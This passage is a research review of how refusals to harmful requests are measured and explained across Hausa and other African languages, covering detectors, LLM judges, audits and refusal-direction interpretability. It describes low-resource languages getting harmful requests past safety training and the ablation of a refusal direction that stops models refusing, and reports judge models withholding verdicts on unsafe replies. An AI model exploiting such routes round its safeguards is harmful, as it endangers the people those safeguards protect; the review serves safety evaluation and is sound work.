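The easiest way to count refusals is to have a program mark any reply that contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm unable to". Some researchers add a length rule to catch short refusals that the phrases miss. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, combined three phrases with a threshold of 50 characters.

Lists of refusal phrases make mistakes even in English. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat people who defend computer systems, three researchers labelled 200 replies by hand. The phrase list matched their majority label 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and it counted more replies as refusals than they did. The original pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* contained a straight apostrophe, so it missed "I can't" wherever a model had used a curly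 one.

A model that declines in Hausa might write *ba zan iya taimaka maka ba* ("I can't help you"), which contains none of the English phrases on the list. A translated list would help, but it would need to include spelling variants, such as *hakuri* for *haƙuri*, a common word in Hausa apologies.

Models sometimes answer a Hausa prompt in English, and the list then detects refusals normally. As a result, a model that refuses Hausa speakers in English can get a higher measured refusal rate than one that refuses them just as often in Hausa.

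### Trained refusal detectors

A refusal detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of refusals and other replies. It can recognise a refusal that uses none of the stock phrases, but its accuracy depends on the quality of its labels. Most labels for *refusal_classifier*, an open detector on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, came from a vote among other detectors and LLM judges, so it can inherit any weakness they share.

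*Multilingual Refusal Classifier*, the documentation of an open detector, reports 91.5% accuracy but warns of inconsistent predictions in low-resource languages. It compares languages using ten translated examples in six major languages. In one example, the detector labelled the English version a valid answer but the French, Russian and Arabic versions refusals. One would expect it to be less consistent in Hausa than in these major languages.

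In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on prompts and replies in English and ten African languages, including Hausa. On new scenarios from the same dataset, it scored above 90 F1 in both English and the African languages, while the existing multilingual detector scored below 70.

The test behind this apparently large improvement has a serious weakness. The detector sees the prompt as well as the reply, and in the dataset every unsafe prompt comes with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. A detector could therefore give the right label by judging only whether the prompt was harmful. Azime and colleagues found that one open model could sort the African-language prompts into safe and unsafe with an F1 of 90.6, so this shortcut could be enough for a high score. There is no direct evidence that the detector takes the shortcut, but the test could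 not reveal it. A better test would include harmful requests that a model fulfilled and harmless ones that it refused, which are the cases an audit most needs to find.

The replies were also tidier than real ones. Grok 3 wrote them in English, with instructions to make the refusals clear and give reasons for them, and Google Translate translated them into the African languages for native speakers to check. None of the examples was meant to be a deflection. If a model answers a harmful request with garbled Hausa, the reply fits neither of the detector's two labels, and a detector that relied on the prompt would probably label it a refusal.

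Azime and colleagues then ran both detectors on replies from real models. The older detector found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most African languages, though Amharic and Swahili were among the exceptions. It found more in English. Their own detector found more refusals in the African languages than the older one did, so some of the apparent gap between languages came from the choice of detector.

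They suggest that the older detector missed refusals because it had no training specific to African languages and because it reads at most 512 tokens, the word fragments into which models divide text. The first reason seems more important, since the prompts are short and a refusal usually comes near the start of a reply. But the shortcut would also raise the new detector's count. Without human labels for the same replies, it is hard to know which detector was more accurate.

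### LLM judges

An LLM judge can follow detailed instructions and choose among several labels, so it can separate deflections from refusals. That makes it attractive for languages in which human annotators are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Four of those 33 concerned safety or toxicity. Only one combined the verdicts of several judges, and the review found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much.

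For Hausa, the obvious risk is that the judge misreads replies. GPT-4.1, the judge in TukaBench, disagreed with native speakers on three in ten Hausa replies. The amount of text in a language is only a rough guide to how well a judge will do. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint test by several governments, in which LLM judges scored replies in ten languages and people then reviewed the results in the languages they knew. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the judges differed most from the human experts in Telugu and Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of digital text. Swahili was the only African language in the test.

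A judge may also fail to detect that a reply is badly written. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared LLM judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Their scores were moderately correlated for grammar (0.46), but the correlation was only 0.16 for whether the text was proper Bashkir, too weak to distinguish from chance. On that criterion, the judges rated the small, old GPT-2 model above a much larger Russian one, while the native speakers did the opposite. Results from Bashkir may not carry over to Hausa, but a judge with the same weakness would have trouble telling a deliberate Hausa refusal from a confused reply that contains no harmful information.

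Finally, LLM judges have their own safety training and may refuse to give a verdict. Azime and colleagues measured how often three candidate judges failed to return one on replies to unsafe prompts, after up to three retries.

| Judge | No verdict, English prompts | No verdict, African-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% |

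Researchers who dropped cases with missing verdicts would probably lose many of the most harmful ones. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they would also lose seven times as many in the African languages as in English, and so would be comparing the languages on different prompts. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason.

### When bad writing looks like a refusal

GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each reply was safe because the model had recognised the risk or only because the reply was useless. Azime and colleagues call the second case "incidental non-assistance". This category is narrower than TukaBench's deflection label because it excludes deliberate steering towards something safe, which they count as appropriate, as they do outright refusals.

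The judge also scored each reply on how well it handled the risk and on language quality, which included relevance and completeness. The table gives averages on a scale of 0 to 100 for five of the models. The African figures cover all ten languages, so they do not measure Hausa separately.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
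|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The judge gave each reply one of four marks, which correspond to 0, 33, 67 and 100 on this scale. GPT-OSS 20B's African-language replies averaged 6.4 for language, so at least four in five got the lowest mark. A test that counted only harmful answers could make such a model look very safe.

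The judge's instructions were to count an incoherent reply as a safety failure even if it contained nothing dangerous, and some of the prompts were harmless. Llama 3.1 8B's low safety scores therefore do not mean that it gave harmful answers to two thirds of the requests. This scoring method is reasonable for a safeguard, but its results are not comparable with an attack success rate. GPT-5.6 Luna's very high scores should also be read with some caution, because the judge is a closely related model and LLM judges tend to favour their own output.

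Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* found the same problem with prompts that mixed languages. It classified about 30% of the replies from Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, as confused output. With only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the model would have scored 96% safe. If that figure counts all the confused replies as safe, the model handled only about two thirds of the requests properly.

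### What native speakers add

Native speakers can read the reply, which removes the largest source of error, but they still need a rule for replies that apologise and then help anyway. Matching against a phrase list would classify such a reply as a refusal, while Azime and colleagues told their judge to classify it as harmful assistance if the help is meaningful. Without a shared rule, two fluent Hausa speakers could easily disagree about it.

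Measured agreement also depends on how researchers put the question. To check GPT-5.6 Sol, Azime and colleagues asked reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba whether they agreed with its labels. Agreement ranged from 87% in Yoruba to 96% in Swahili. In Amharic it was at least 92%, compared with 57% for GPT-4.1 in TukaBench. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much newer model and may read Amharic better. But people also tend to accept a plausible label they are shown, and TukaBench's annotators had to choose a label themselves. The GPT-5.6 Sol check did not include Hausa.

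### LSR: a large fall in refusals

In *LSR*, Godwin Abuh Faruna audited one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. The audit used 14 harmful requests per language in English, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English and about 40% in Hausa.

With only 14 requests, one reply changes the rate by 7 percentage points. The published rates are approximate, so the table also gives the nearest whole number of refusals. "Drift" is Faruna's measure of how much of the English refusal behaviour a model loses in another language:

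drift = 1 − *R*<sub>L</sub> / *R*<sub>EN</sub>,

where *R*<sub>L</sub> is the refusal rate in the language and *R*<sub>EN</sub> the rate in English.

| Language | Refusal rate | Nearest count out of 14 | Reported drift | Drift from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 8 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | 50% | 7 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | 40% | 6 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
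| Igala | 35% | 5 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

All four reported drift values are plain differences, although Faruna's formula uses a ratio. For Hausa, the formula gives 1 − 0.40/0.90 = 0.56, but the reported value is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. This mistake makes the loss look slightly smaller than it would under Faruna's definition, but it does not affect the refusal rates.

The Hausa refusal rate, 6 out of 14, is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 67%. Even so, the drop from 13 refusals in English to 6 in Hausa would be unlikely if the true rates were equal. The ranking of the African languages could be due to chance, because each is separated from the next by about one reply.

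Faruna nevertheless reads this order as evidence that refusals weaken as training data gets scarcer, and describes Yoruba as having the largest digital footprint of the four. But according to a table in AfriGuard, MADLAD, a large collection of web text, has 630 megabytes of Hausa, 251 of Igbo and 239 of Yoruba. If data were the main cause, Hausa should have come first among these three, not last.

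A more serious problem is that the English requests were direct, while those in Hausa and the other African languages had the same harmful aim but used culturally familiar framings such as role-play. A model might refuse less often because of the language, the framing, or both. Faruna states that language was the dominant factor and that the model also refused most framed requests in English, but gives no separate rates for those requests. TukaBench found that an African setting alone can make models less safe in English, so the framing could plausibly explain a good part of the fall in refusals.

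Faruna also argues that writing the requests directly in Hausa, instead of translating them by machine, separates safety failures from comprehension failures. Writing in Hausa removes translation errors from the prompt, but it doesn't improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's ability to read the language.

Faruna's method of counting refusals adds another error. The program searched for ten English words and phrases and also treated any reply shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal. It had only two labels, "refusal" and "compliant", which leads to some odd results.

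| Reply to a harmful request in Hausa | Label under the rule |
|---|---|
| Refusal in Hausa, 20 words or more | Compliant |
| Refusal in Hausa, under 20 words | Refusal |
| Refusal in English with a listed phrase | Refusal |
| Long, confused reply in Hausa | Compliant |
| Short, confused reply in Hausa | Refusal |
| Harmful answer that opens with "I apologize" | Refusal |

If Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in Hausa, the program could detect a refusal only by its length. The 40% may then measure short replies more than refusals. Faruna acknowledges that the program would miss refusals in African languages and recommends replacing it with a classifier trained on human labels.

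These errors could raise or lower the measured Hausa refusal rate, but the most common is probably missing a long refusal in Hausa, which makes the gap with English look wider. If four of the eight replies counted as compliant were really refusals in Hausa, the refusal rate would rise from 43% to 71%, and the difference from English would no longer be statistically significant.

Faruna counts replies without a recognised refusal as compliance and concludes that the model may comply with 45–65% of harmful requests in the four languages. The data do not support this, because those replies also include deflections and refusals that were not recognised. The evidence is better for a few individual failures. Faruna describes one harmful answer in each African language, including Hausa, where the direct English request did not produce one.

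### HausaSafety: the same requests in both languages

HausaSafety, a larger audit, avoids the problem of unequal framing. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests about Nigerian threats such as local fraud schemes, exam cheating and election interference. They worded each request in four ways, and native speakers drafted the Hausa versions. Testing three models in two languages produced 1,440 replies, which Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled as safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies varied greatly with the wording, but GPT-5.1 did worse in Hausa with all four wordings.

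Each model gave 240 replies per language. The table's last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated as if the replies in the two languages were independent samples.

| Model | Safe in English | Safe in Hausa | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | −14.6 | −23 to −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | +2.5 | −5 to +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% | +7.5 | −1 to +16 |

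The drop for GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.001), but the gain for Claude Opus 4.5 is not (*p* ≈ 0.10). Said and Sani still present the gain as a "reverse linguistic vulnerability" and suggest that uncertainty about the Hausa made the model more cautious. That could be true, but the audit uses only two labels, so a "safe" reply might be a refusal or a harmless misunderstanding. Deflections would produce the same gain without any extra caution.

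The calculation is simplified. The 240 replies come from only 60 underlying requests, so they contain less information than 240 independent replies would, and the real intervals could be wider. But because the same requests appear in both languages, a paired test, which counts how many replies changed from safe to unsafe and how many changed the other way, can detect smaller differences.

Said and Sani publish one of the two counts this test needs, the number of requests that each model handled safely in English but not in Hausa. For Claude Opus 4.5, that number is 10. The model gave 89 safe replies in English and 107 in Hausa, so it must have handled 28 requests safely in Hausa but not in English. A split of 28 to 10 would be statistically significant, and the gain in Hausa would look real after all.

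Said and Sani's counts can't all be right. GPT-5.1 gave 109 safe replies in English and 74 in Hausa, so at least 35 must have turned unsafe, but they report 18. They also say those 18 are 37.5% of the model's safe English replies, which would mean it had 48 instead of 109. Their total for all three models is 35, which is the minimum for GPT-5.1 alone. Their overall estimate that 13.5% of safe English replies turned unsafe in Hausa must therefore be too low. If the counts for the other two models are correct, it should be at least 20%.

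The safe rates are consistent with the totals elsewhere in the paper, apart from slightly different figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in the abstract. The mistake is probably in how Said and Sani matched the English and Hausa replies. This doesn't affect the drop for GPT-5.1, but it makes the count of 10 for Claude too doubtful to use in a paired test.

### How the judge could change the HausaSafety results

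To check the judge, two experts labelled 270 of the replies. They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge labelled 234 of the replies correctly. Of its 36 errors, 26 were unsafe replies labelled safe and 10 were safe replies labelled unsafe.

Said and Sani give these errors as rates of 9.6% and 3.7% and conclude that the judge misses one violation in ten. But they divided both numbers by all 270 replies, and a miss rate should be a share of the unsafe replies only. Their reported precision of 94.4% implies that the judge correctly flagged about 169 replies, so it missed 26 of roughly 195 unsafe replies, or 13%. It wrongly flagged 10 of roughly 75 safe replies, also 13%.

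The published check does not separate the misses by language, which is the most important detail for Hausa. If half the sample was in Hausa, 18 misses in Hausa and 8 in English could create an apparent gain of about 7 points where there was none, which is nearly the whole gain for Claude Opus 4.5. The same imbalance would mean that the drop for GPT-5.1 was larger than reported. The drop is the more reliable of the two findings because TukaBench's judge seemed to overlook many harmful Hausa answers.

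Gemini 2.5 Flash may also have favoured Gemini 3 Pro when judging its replies, since both are Gemini models. In a separate check of 150 replies, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them as safe. The two judges agreed exactly on Claude Opus 4.5. Said and Sani call this a systematic "kinship bias". But if the 150 replies were divided evenly among the three models, the difference is only four replies, which is weak evidence of a systematic bias.

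Said and Sani used standard Hausa throughout and expect that slang and mixed language would make the models even less safe. TukaBench's results with Hausa–English code-switching offer limited support for this, since the rate of harmful answers changed little for most models.

### What the two audits support together

The best-supported conclusion is that a model's safety in English can't be assumed in Hausa. GPT-5.1 gave clearly fewer safe replies when native speakers translated the same requests into Hausa, and the judge's likely errors would not account for the difference. *LSR* suggests a similar drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its size is unknown because the study used unequal requests and an English phrase list.

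The audits do not support a "Hausa penalty" that applies to every model. Gemini 3 Pro was about as unsafe in English as in Hausa, and Claude Opus 4.5 may have been somewhat safer in Hausa. Gemini 3 Pro's result is consistent with the 50-point fall for Gemini 2.5 Flash being an artefact of LSR's design, but it can't prove this because the two are different models.

In HausaSafety, the three models gave unsafe replies to between 55% and 75% of the requests even in English, and 200 of the 480 prompts drew unsafe replies from all three. Many of the prompts were worded indirectly, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. But for this set of Nigerian threats, the failure rate common to English and Hausa was much larger than the gap between them.

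Better labels would settle several of these doubts. Said and Sani would have to arrange the labelling themselves, because they have published their prompts and code but withheld the replies, some of which contain dangerous instructions. At TukaBench's rate of 20 cents per label, three native speakers could each label all 720 Hausa replies, using a separate label for deflections, for about $430.

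## Why an English refusal may not carry over inside the model

Sorting a model's replies can show that it refuses less often in Hausa than in English, but not why. With open models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. Some have concluded that the internal signal behind English refusals barely appears when the request is in an African language, but their measurements have serious problems, and other researchers have found the signal where it was thought to be missing. The conclusion may still be true of some small models.

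### From text to refusal

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of several thousand numbers for each token and passes these lists through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer adjusts a token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, so by the middle layers, the numbers for a word like "bank" also reflect the earlier part of the sentence. These numbers are the model's activations, or internal state.

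At the last token of the prompt, the final layer produces a probability for every possible next token. A refusal usually starts here, since the model will probably decline if "Sorry" is the most likely opening. A harmful request in Hausa can fail to trigger a refusal because its tokens are too fragmentary, because the layers don't turn them into anything resembling harmful English text, or because they do but the model still doesn't refuse.

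### What tokenisation costs

A tokeniser's vocabulary consists of sequences that were frequent in its training text, so common English words get a token each while words in other languages break into pieces. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured the difference on professional translations of the same sentences. The table shows results for GPT-5's tokeniser, with the last column giving the number of words that fit into a limit of 128,000 tokens.

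| Language and script | Tokens per word | Relative to English | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,000 |
| Hausa (Latin) | 1.64 | 1.35 | 78,000 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 1.87 | 1.54 | 68,000 |
| Yoruba (Latin) | 2.26 | 1.85 | 57,000 |
| Amharic (Ge'ez) | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,000 |
| Bambara (N'Ko) | 10.86 | 8.92 | 12,000 |

The same conversation takes about seven times as many tokens in Amharic as in English. Companies charge developers by the token, so this "token tax" makes the Amharic conversation about seven times as expensive. The conversation also takes about seven times as long to generate.

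Computers store each Ge'ez character as three bytes, and a tokeniser with few Ge'ez entries has to fall back on those bytes. The script doesn't require this. Amharic needs 9.68 times as many tokens as English with Llama 3.1's tokeniser, but only 2.47 times as many with Gemma 4's, which has a much larger vocabulary. *FIDEL* (Reda and Pinter, 2026) trained a tokeniser for languages that use the script and got about 1.35 tokens per word, close to the rate for English with GPT-5's tokeniser.

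Even a tokeniser with good coverage can hide how Amharic words are related. Amharic builds words from a root of consonants, and each Ge'ez character combines a consonant with a vowel. *Säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbabbäru* ("they shattered") share the root *s-b-r*, but one ends in the character for *rä* and the other in the character for *ru*. A tokeniser treats these two characters as unrelated symbols. Reda and Pinter separated the consonants from the vowels and trained otherwise identical models on the result. The models got consistently better at classifying news, but some versions got worse at judging sentiment, so tokenisation clearly affects what a model learns.

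It is less clear how much fragmentation harms comprehension. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. In all 50 pairings of ten models and five subjects, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word, and 12 of these trends remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But languages with little training text also tend to get more tokens per word, and the study did not separate the effects of the two.

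Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token premium and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. GPT-4o scored 59% in Amharic and 37% in Wolof, even though Wolof needs only 1.52 times as many tokens as English. This conflicts less with Lundin and colleagues' results than it seems to, because none of their GPT-4o trends remained significant after the correction. The amount of training text probably matters more than the number of tokens, at least for large models.

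Hausa in Latin script had the lowest premium of the 19 African languages in Somide's main comparison, so fragmentation is a poor explanation for missing refusals in Hausa. Fragmentation could matter more for Hausa or Kanuri written in Ajami and for Fulfulde written in Adlam, whose letters take four bytes each, but Somide's results don't cover these cases.

### The refusal direction

To look for the signal behind refusals, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through a model. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, and subtract the averages:

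*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Any two sets of text will differ somehow, so the arrow may have nothing to do with refusing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested this by removing the part of the activations that lay along the arrow. Chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests then largely stopped refusing. Adding the arrow instead made the models refuse harmless requests. This is why *r* is called the refusal direction.

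Representing refusal as a single direction is an approximation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to each other than to refusals based on a lack of ability. A model that declines because it can't read Hausa may therefore be in a different internal state from one that recognises a dangerous request.

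### What LoDNA measured

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compares the English refusal direction with its counterparts in Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Twi, a language of Ghana. Its dataset, LoDNA, builds on Do-Not-Answer, a public English safety test. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the test's prompts to produce a literal version, then rewrote each prompt in the phrasing and context of their own community. For Twi, they also adapted some English prompts that community members had written.

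The main measurements come from Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A fourth model, AfriqueQwen 8B, has extra training on African languages but no safety training. The researchers used it only for visual comparisons and a review of its replies.

At layer 16, they computed *r*<sub>en</sub> from English prompts and *r*<sub>target</sub> from prompts in each African language. They then calculated how much of the English direction was left:

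retained component = (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>target</sub>) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A value of 100% means that going from harmless to harmful prompts moves the activations as far along the English arrow as it does in English. A value of 0% means no movement along the arrow, and a negative value means movement in the opposite direction.

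The retained component is 4.73 / 17.32 = 27.3% for literal Swahili prompts in Llama and 3.03 / 311.94 = 1.0% for literal Hausa prompts in Qwen2.5. The denominators differ because the models use numbers on different scales, and the division removes this difference. The table gives the literal version first, then the localised one.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
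| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Swahili in Llama is the only case above 10%, and half of the literal values are negative. Localising the prompts lowered the retained component in 10 of the 12 cases, but never by much more than 3 percentage points.

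The retained component equals the cosine similarity of the two arrows (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) multiplied by the length of *r*<sub>target</sub> relative to *r*<sub>en</sub>. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine is 0.46 and the relative length is about 59%, compared with 0.03 and about 30% for Hausa in Qwen2.5. So the harmful and harmless Hausa prompts produced different activations in Qwen2.5, but almost none of the difference lay along the English direction.

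### Two readings of a low score

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. But a model that didn't understand the language at all would also score near zero. If the models do encode the concepts, they need a better link to refusal, but if they don't understand the language, they need to learn it.

The main evidence that the models encoded the prompts' meaning is that the literal and localised arrows have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. Part of this similarity comes from the calculation itself, because both arrows start from the same average of harmless prompts. Suppose that average is at (0, 0), the literal prompts average (10, 1) and the localised ones (10, −1). The cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, even though the two sets have opposite values on the second axis. If that axis represented harm, one set would be above the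 harmless average and the other below it. The literal and localised prompts also share much of their wording, and one published Swahili pair differs by a single word.

The example offered as the clearest case of a model understanding a harmful request but not refusing it is also doubtful. The main text describes a coherent Swahili reply in which Mistral clearly understood the request and complied, but according to the note beside the printed replies, Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had limited understanding of the localised one.

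A bigger problem is that the harmless prompts come from unrelated datasets, while the harmful ones are translations of the same English set. The harmless prompts come from a collection of safe and unsafe prompts for English, a parallel English–Twi text for Twi, and versions of the multilingual Aya dataset for the other three languages. Each arrow therefore also contains differences in topic, length and style between the harmful and harmless prompts, and these differences vary by language. The English and Hausa arrows could point in different directions even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. The choice of datasets can't explain every difference, since Hausa and Swahili share a source of harmless prompts and their arrows still differ widely in Llama.

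Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The table has no confidence intervals, and Mistral's English denominator varies from 4.7 to 6.5 depending on the language it is paired with, presumably because the English prompts vary too.

The retained component also predicts refusals poorly. Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to open with any of several standard refusal phrases. Averaged over the models, the probability was 3.6% for literal Hausa prompts and about 0.2% for each of the other languages, even though Hausa had some of the weakest geometric scores. None of these probabilities is high, but phrase lists miss many refusals, and it is hard to judge how low the probabilities are without a figure for English prompts.

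### Is the direction universal?

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study covered English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Removing the English direction also stopped models from refusing most harmful requests in the other languages. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai had about the same effect.

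Yoruba, the only sub-Saharan African language on the list, is the exception. Without any intervention, the three main models failed to refuse between 57% and 83% of harmful Yoruba requests. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced its failure rate in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, while the rate in most other languages fell to zero. Wang and colleagues restrict their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model already refuses reliably. For small models, most of LoDNA's languages fall outside that group, so the two conclusions are compatible.

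Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B. The second column shows the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse, which may include requests that got a confused reply. The third shows the share after Ivanova added the English refusal direction.

| Language | Not refused | Not refused, English direction added |
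|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The Bashkir result is a reason for caution about LoDNA's method. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about −0.01. By LoDNA's measure, almost nothing would have carried over. Yet adding the English direction more than halved the number of requests that got through. The Bashkir signal also matched the English one more closely several layers later, so a measurement at a single layer can miss the match.

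Adding the direction can trigger a refusal in Bashkir, but this doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm, because the same intervention makes models refuse harmless requests in English.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested recognition more directly. They computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt by how far its activations lay along it. Their six low-resource languages included Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, and all the prompts were translations of the same harmful and harmless English sets. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused.

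| Model | English | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% / 0% | 23% / 9% | 4% / 5% | 44% / 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 0% | 39% / 1% | 10% / 7% | 21% / 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% / 2% | 86% / 1% | 73% / 14% | 67% / 30% |

In Amharic, Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests about as rarely as harmless ones, but its activations still differed between the two. Aziz and colleagues measured this difference with the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher along the direction than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 for even the weakest. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in English, often too low to trigger a refusal. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, and some of the repairs researchers have since tried are based on this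 idea.

These results conflict with LoDNA, which found a negative retained component for Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Qwen2.5. This means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Aziz and colleagues used the same two models and found that harmful prompts scored higher in both languages. For each model, they also chose the layer where tests showed that removing the direction reduced refusals most. This was layer 15 in Qwen2.5, close to LoDNA's layer 16, but layer 10 in Llama. LoDNA's unmatched harmless prompts are the most likely cause of the conflict, and Aziz and colleagues' design is better.

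Their title still claims more than their evidence supports. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%, the models scored between 23% and 35% in the African languages and Sinhala. The harmful prompts came from attack benchmarks and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so a model could separate them by recognizing a few words for weapons or drugs without understanding the sentence. A stricter test would use harmless prompts, like those in TukaBench, that share the harmful prompts' vocabulary.

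The knowledge test may also understate the models' knowledge. Gemma refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests and only 1% of harmless ones. It could hardly have told the two apart without understanding some Swahili.

Some failures may come later still, when the model writes its reply. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that used Qwen2.5's activations to flag 84% of harmful Amharic prompts, and they then added the refusal direction. Even so, 52% of all the harmful prompts were flagged but not refused. The only labels were "refused" and "not refused", so if the model could not write a refusal in readable Amharic, its reply would count as "not refused".

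### Small models and frontier models

LoDNA, Ivanova's test and Aziz and colleagues' study all used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Outsiders can't read the activations of GPT-5.2 or Claude, so there is no equivalent measurement for the models most people use. GPT-5.2 refused most of TukaBench's translated Hausa requests, which gives some reason to expect different results for those models.

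*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 replies in Chinese and Hindi, not African languages, that had counted as harmless. All came from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals, and in about half the model had failed to handle the language or produce a usable answer. Among larger and commercial models, genuine refusals made up 70% to 91% of such replies, depending on the language. When a small model seems not to carry its English refusals over to another language, the cause may often be poor command of that language. Larger models may fail for other reasons.

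### Telling three explanations apart

A model may fail to refuse a Hausa request because it doesn't understand Hausa well enough, because its safety training covered too few languages, or because it doesn't recognise a harm framed in local terms. These explanations predict different results in tests that researchers could run on the same model.

| Test | Weak comprehension | Too few languages in safety training | Cultural framing |
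|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to explain the Hausa request in English | Explanation is wrong | Explanation is right | Words are right, local meaning is missing |
| Compare literal and localised Hausa | Few refusals for either | Few refusals for either | Fewer refusals for the localised version |
| Put the localised request in English | Model refuses | Model refuses | Model still fails to refuse |
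| Train on Hausa refusals for other, non-local topics | Little improvement | Large improvement | Little improvement on local harms |

Models can fail to refuse for more than one reason, and the reasons differ by model. Weak comprehension fits Qwen3 32B, which understood few of the Yoruba prompts in Anyanwu and colleagues' study. It does not fit GPT-4o Mini, which understood most of those prompts and almost never refused, or Claude Haiku 4.5, which fulfilled a third of TukaBench's translated Hausa requests. Safety training that didn't carry over better explains the results for these two models.

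Qwen2.5 14B refused most harmful requests in Belarusian, which has far less digital text than English but is closely related to Russian. This suggests that refusals can carry over without much dedicated training. The model may simply understand Belarusian much better than Bashkir or Tajik. Neither Hausa nor Kanuri has such a close relative among the high-resource languages.

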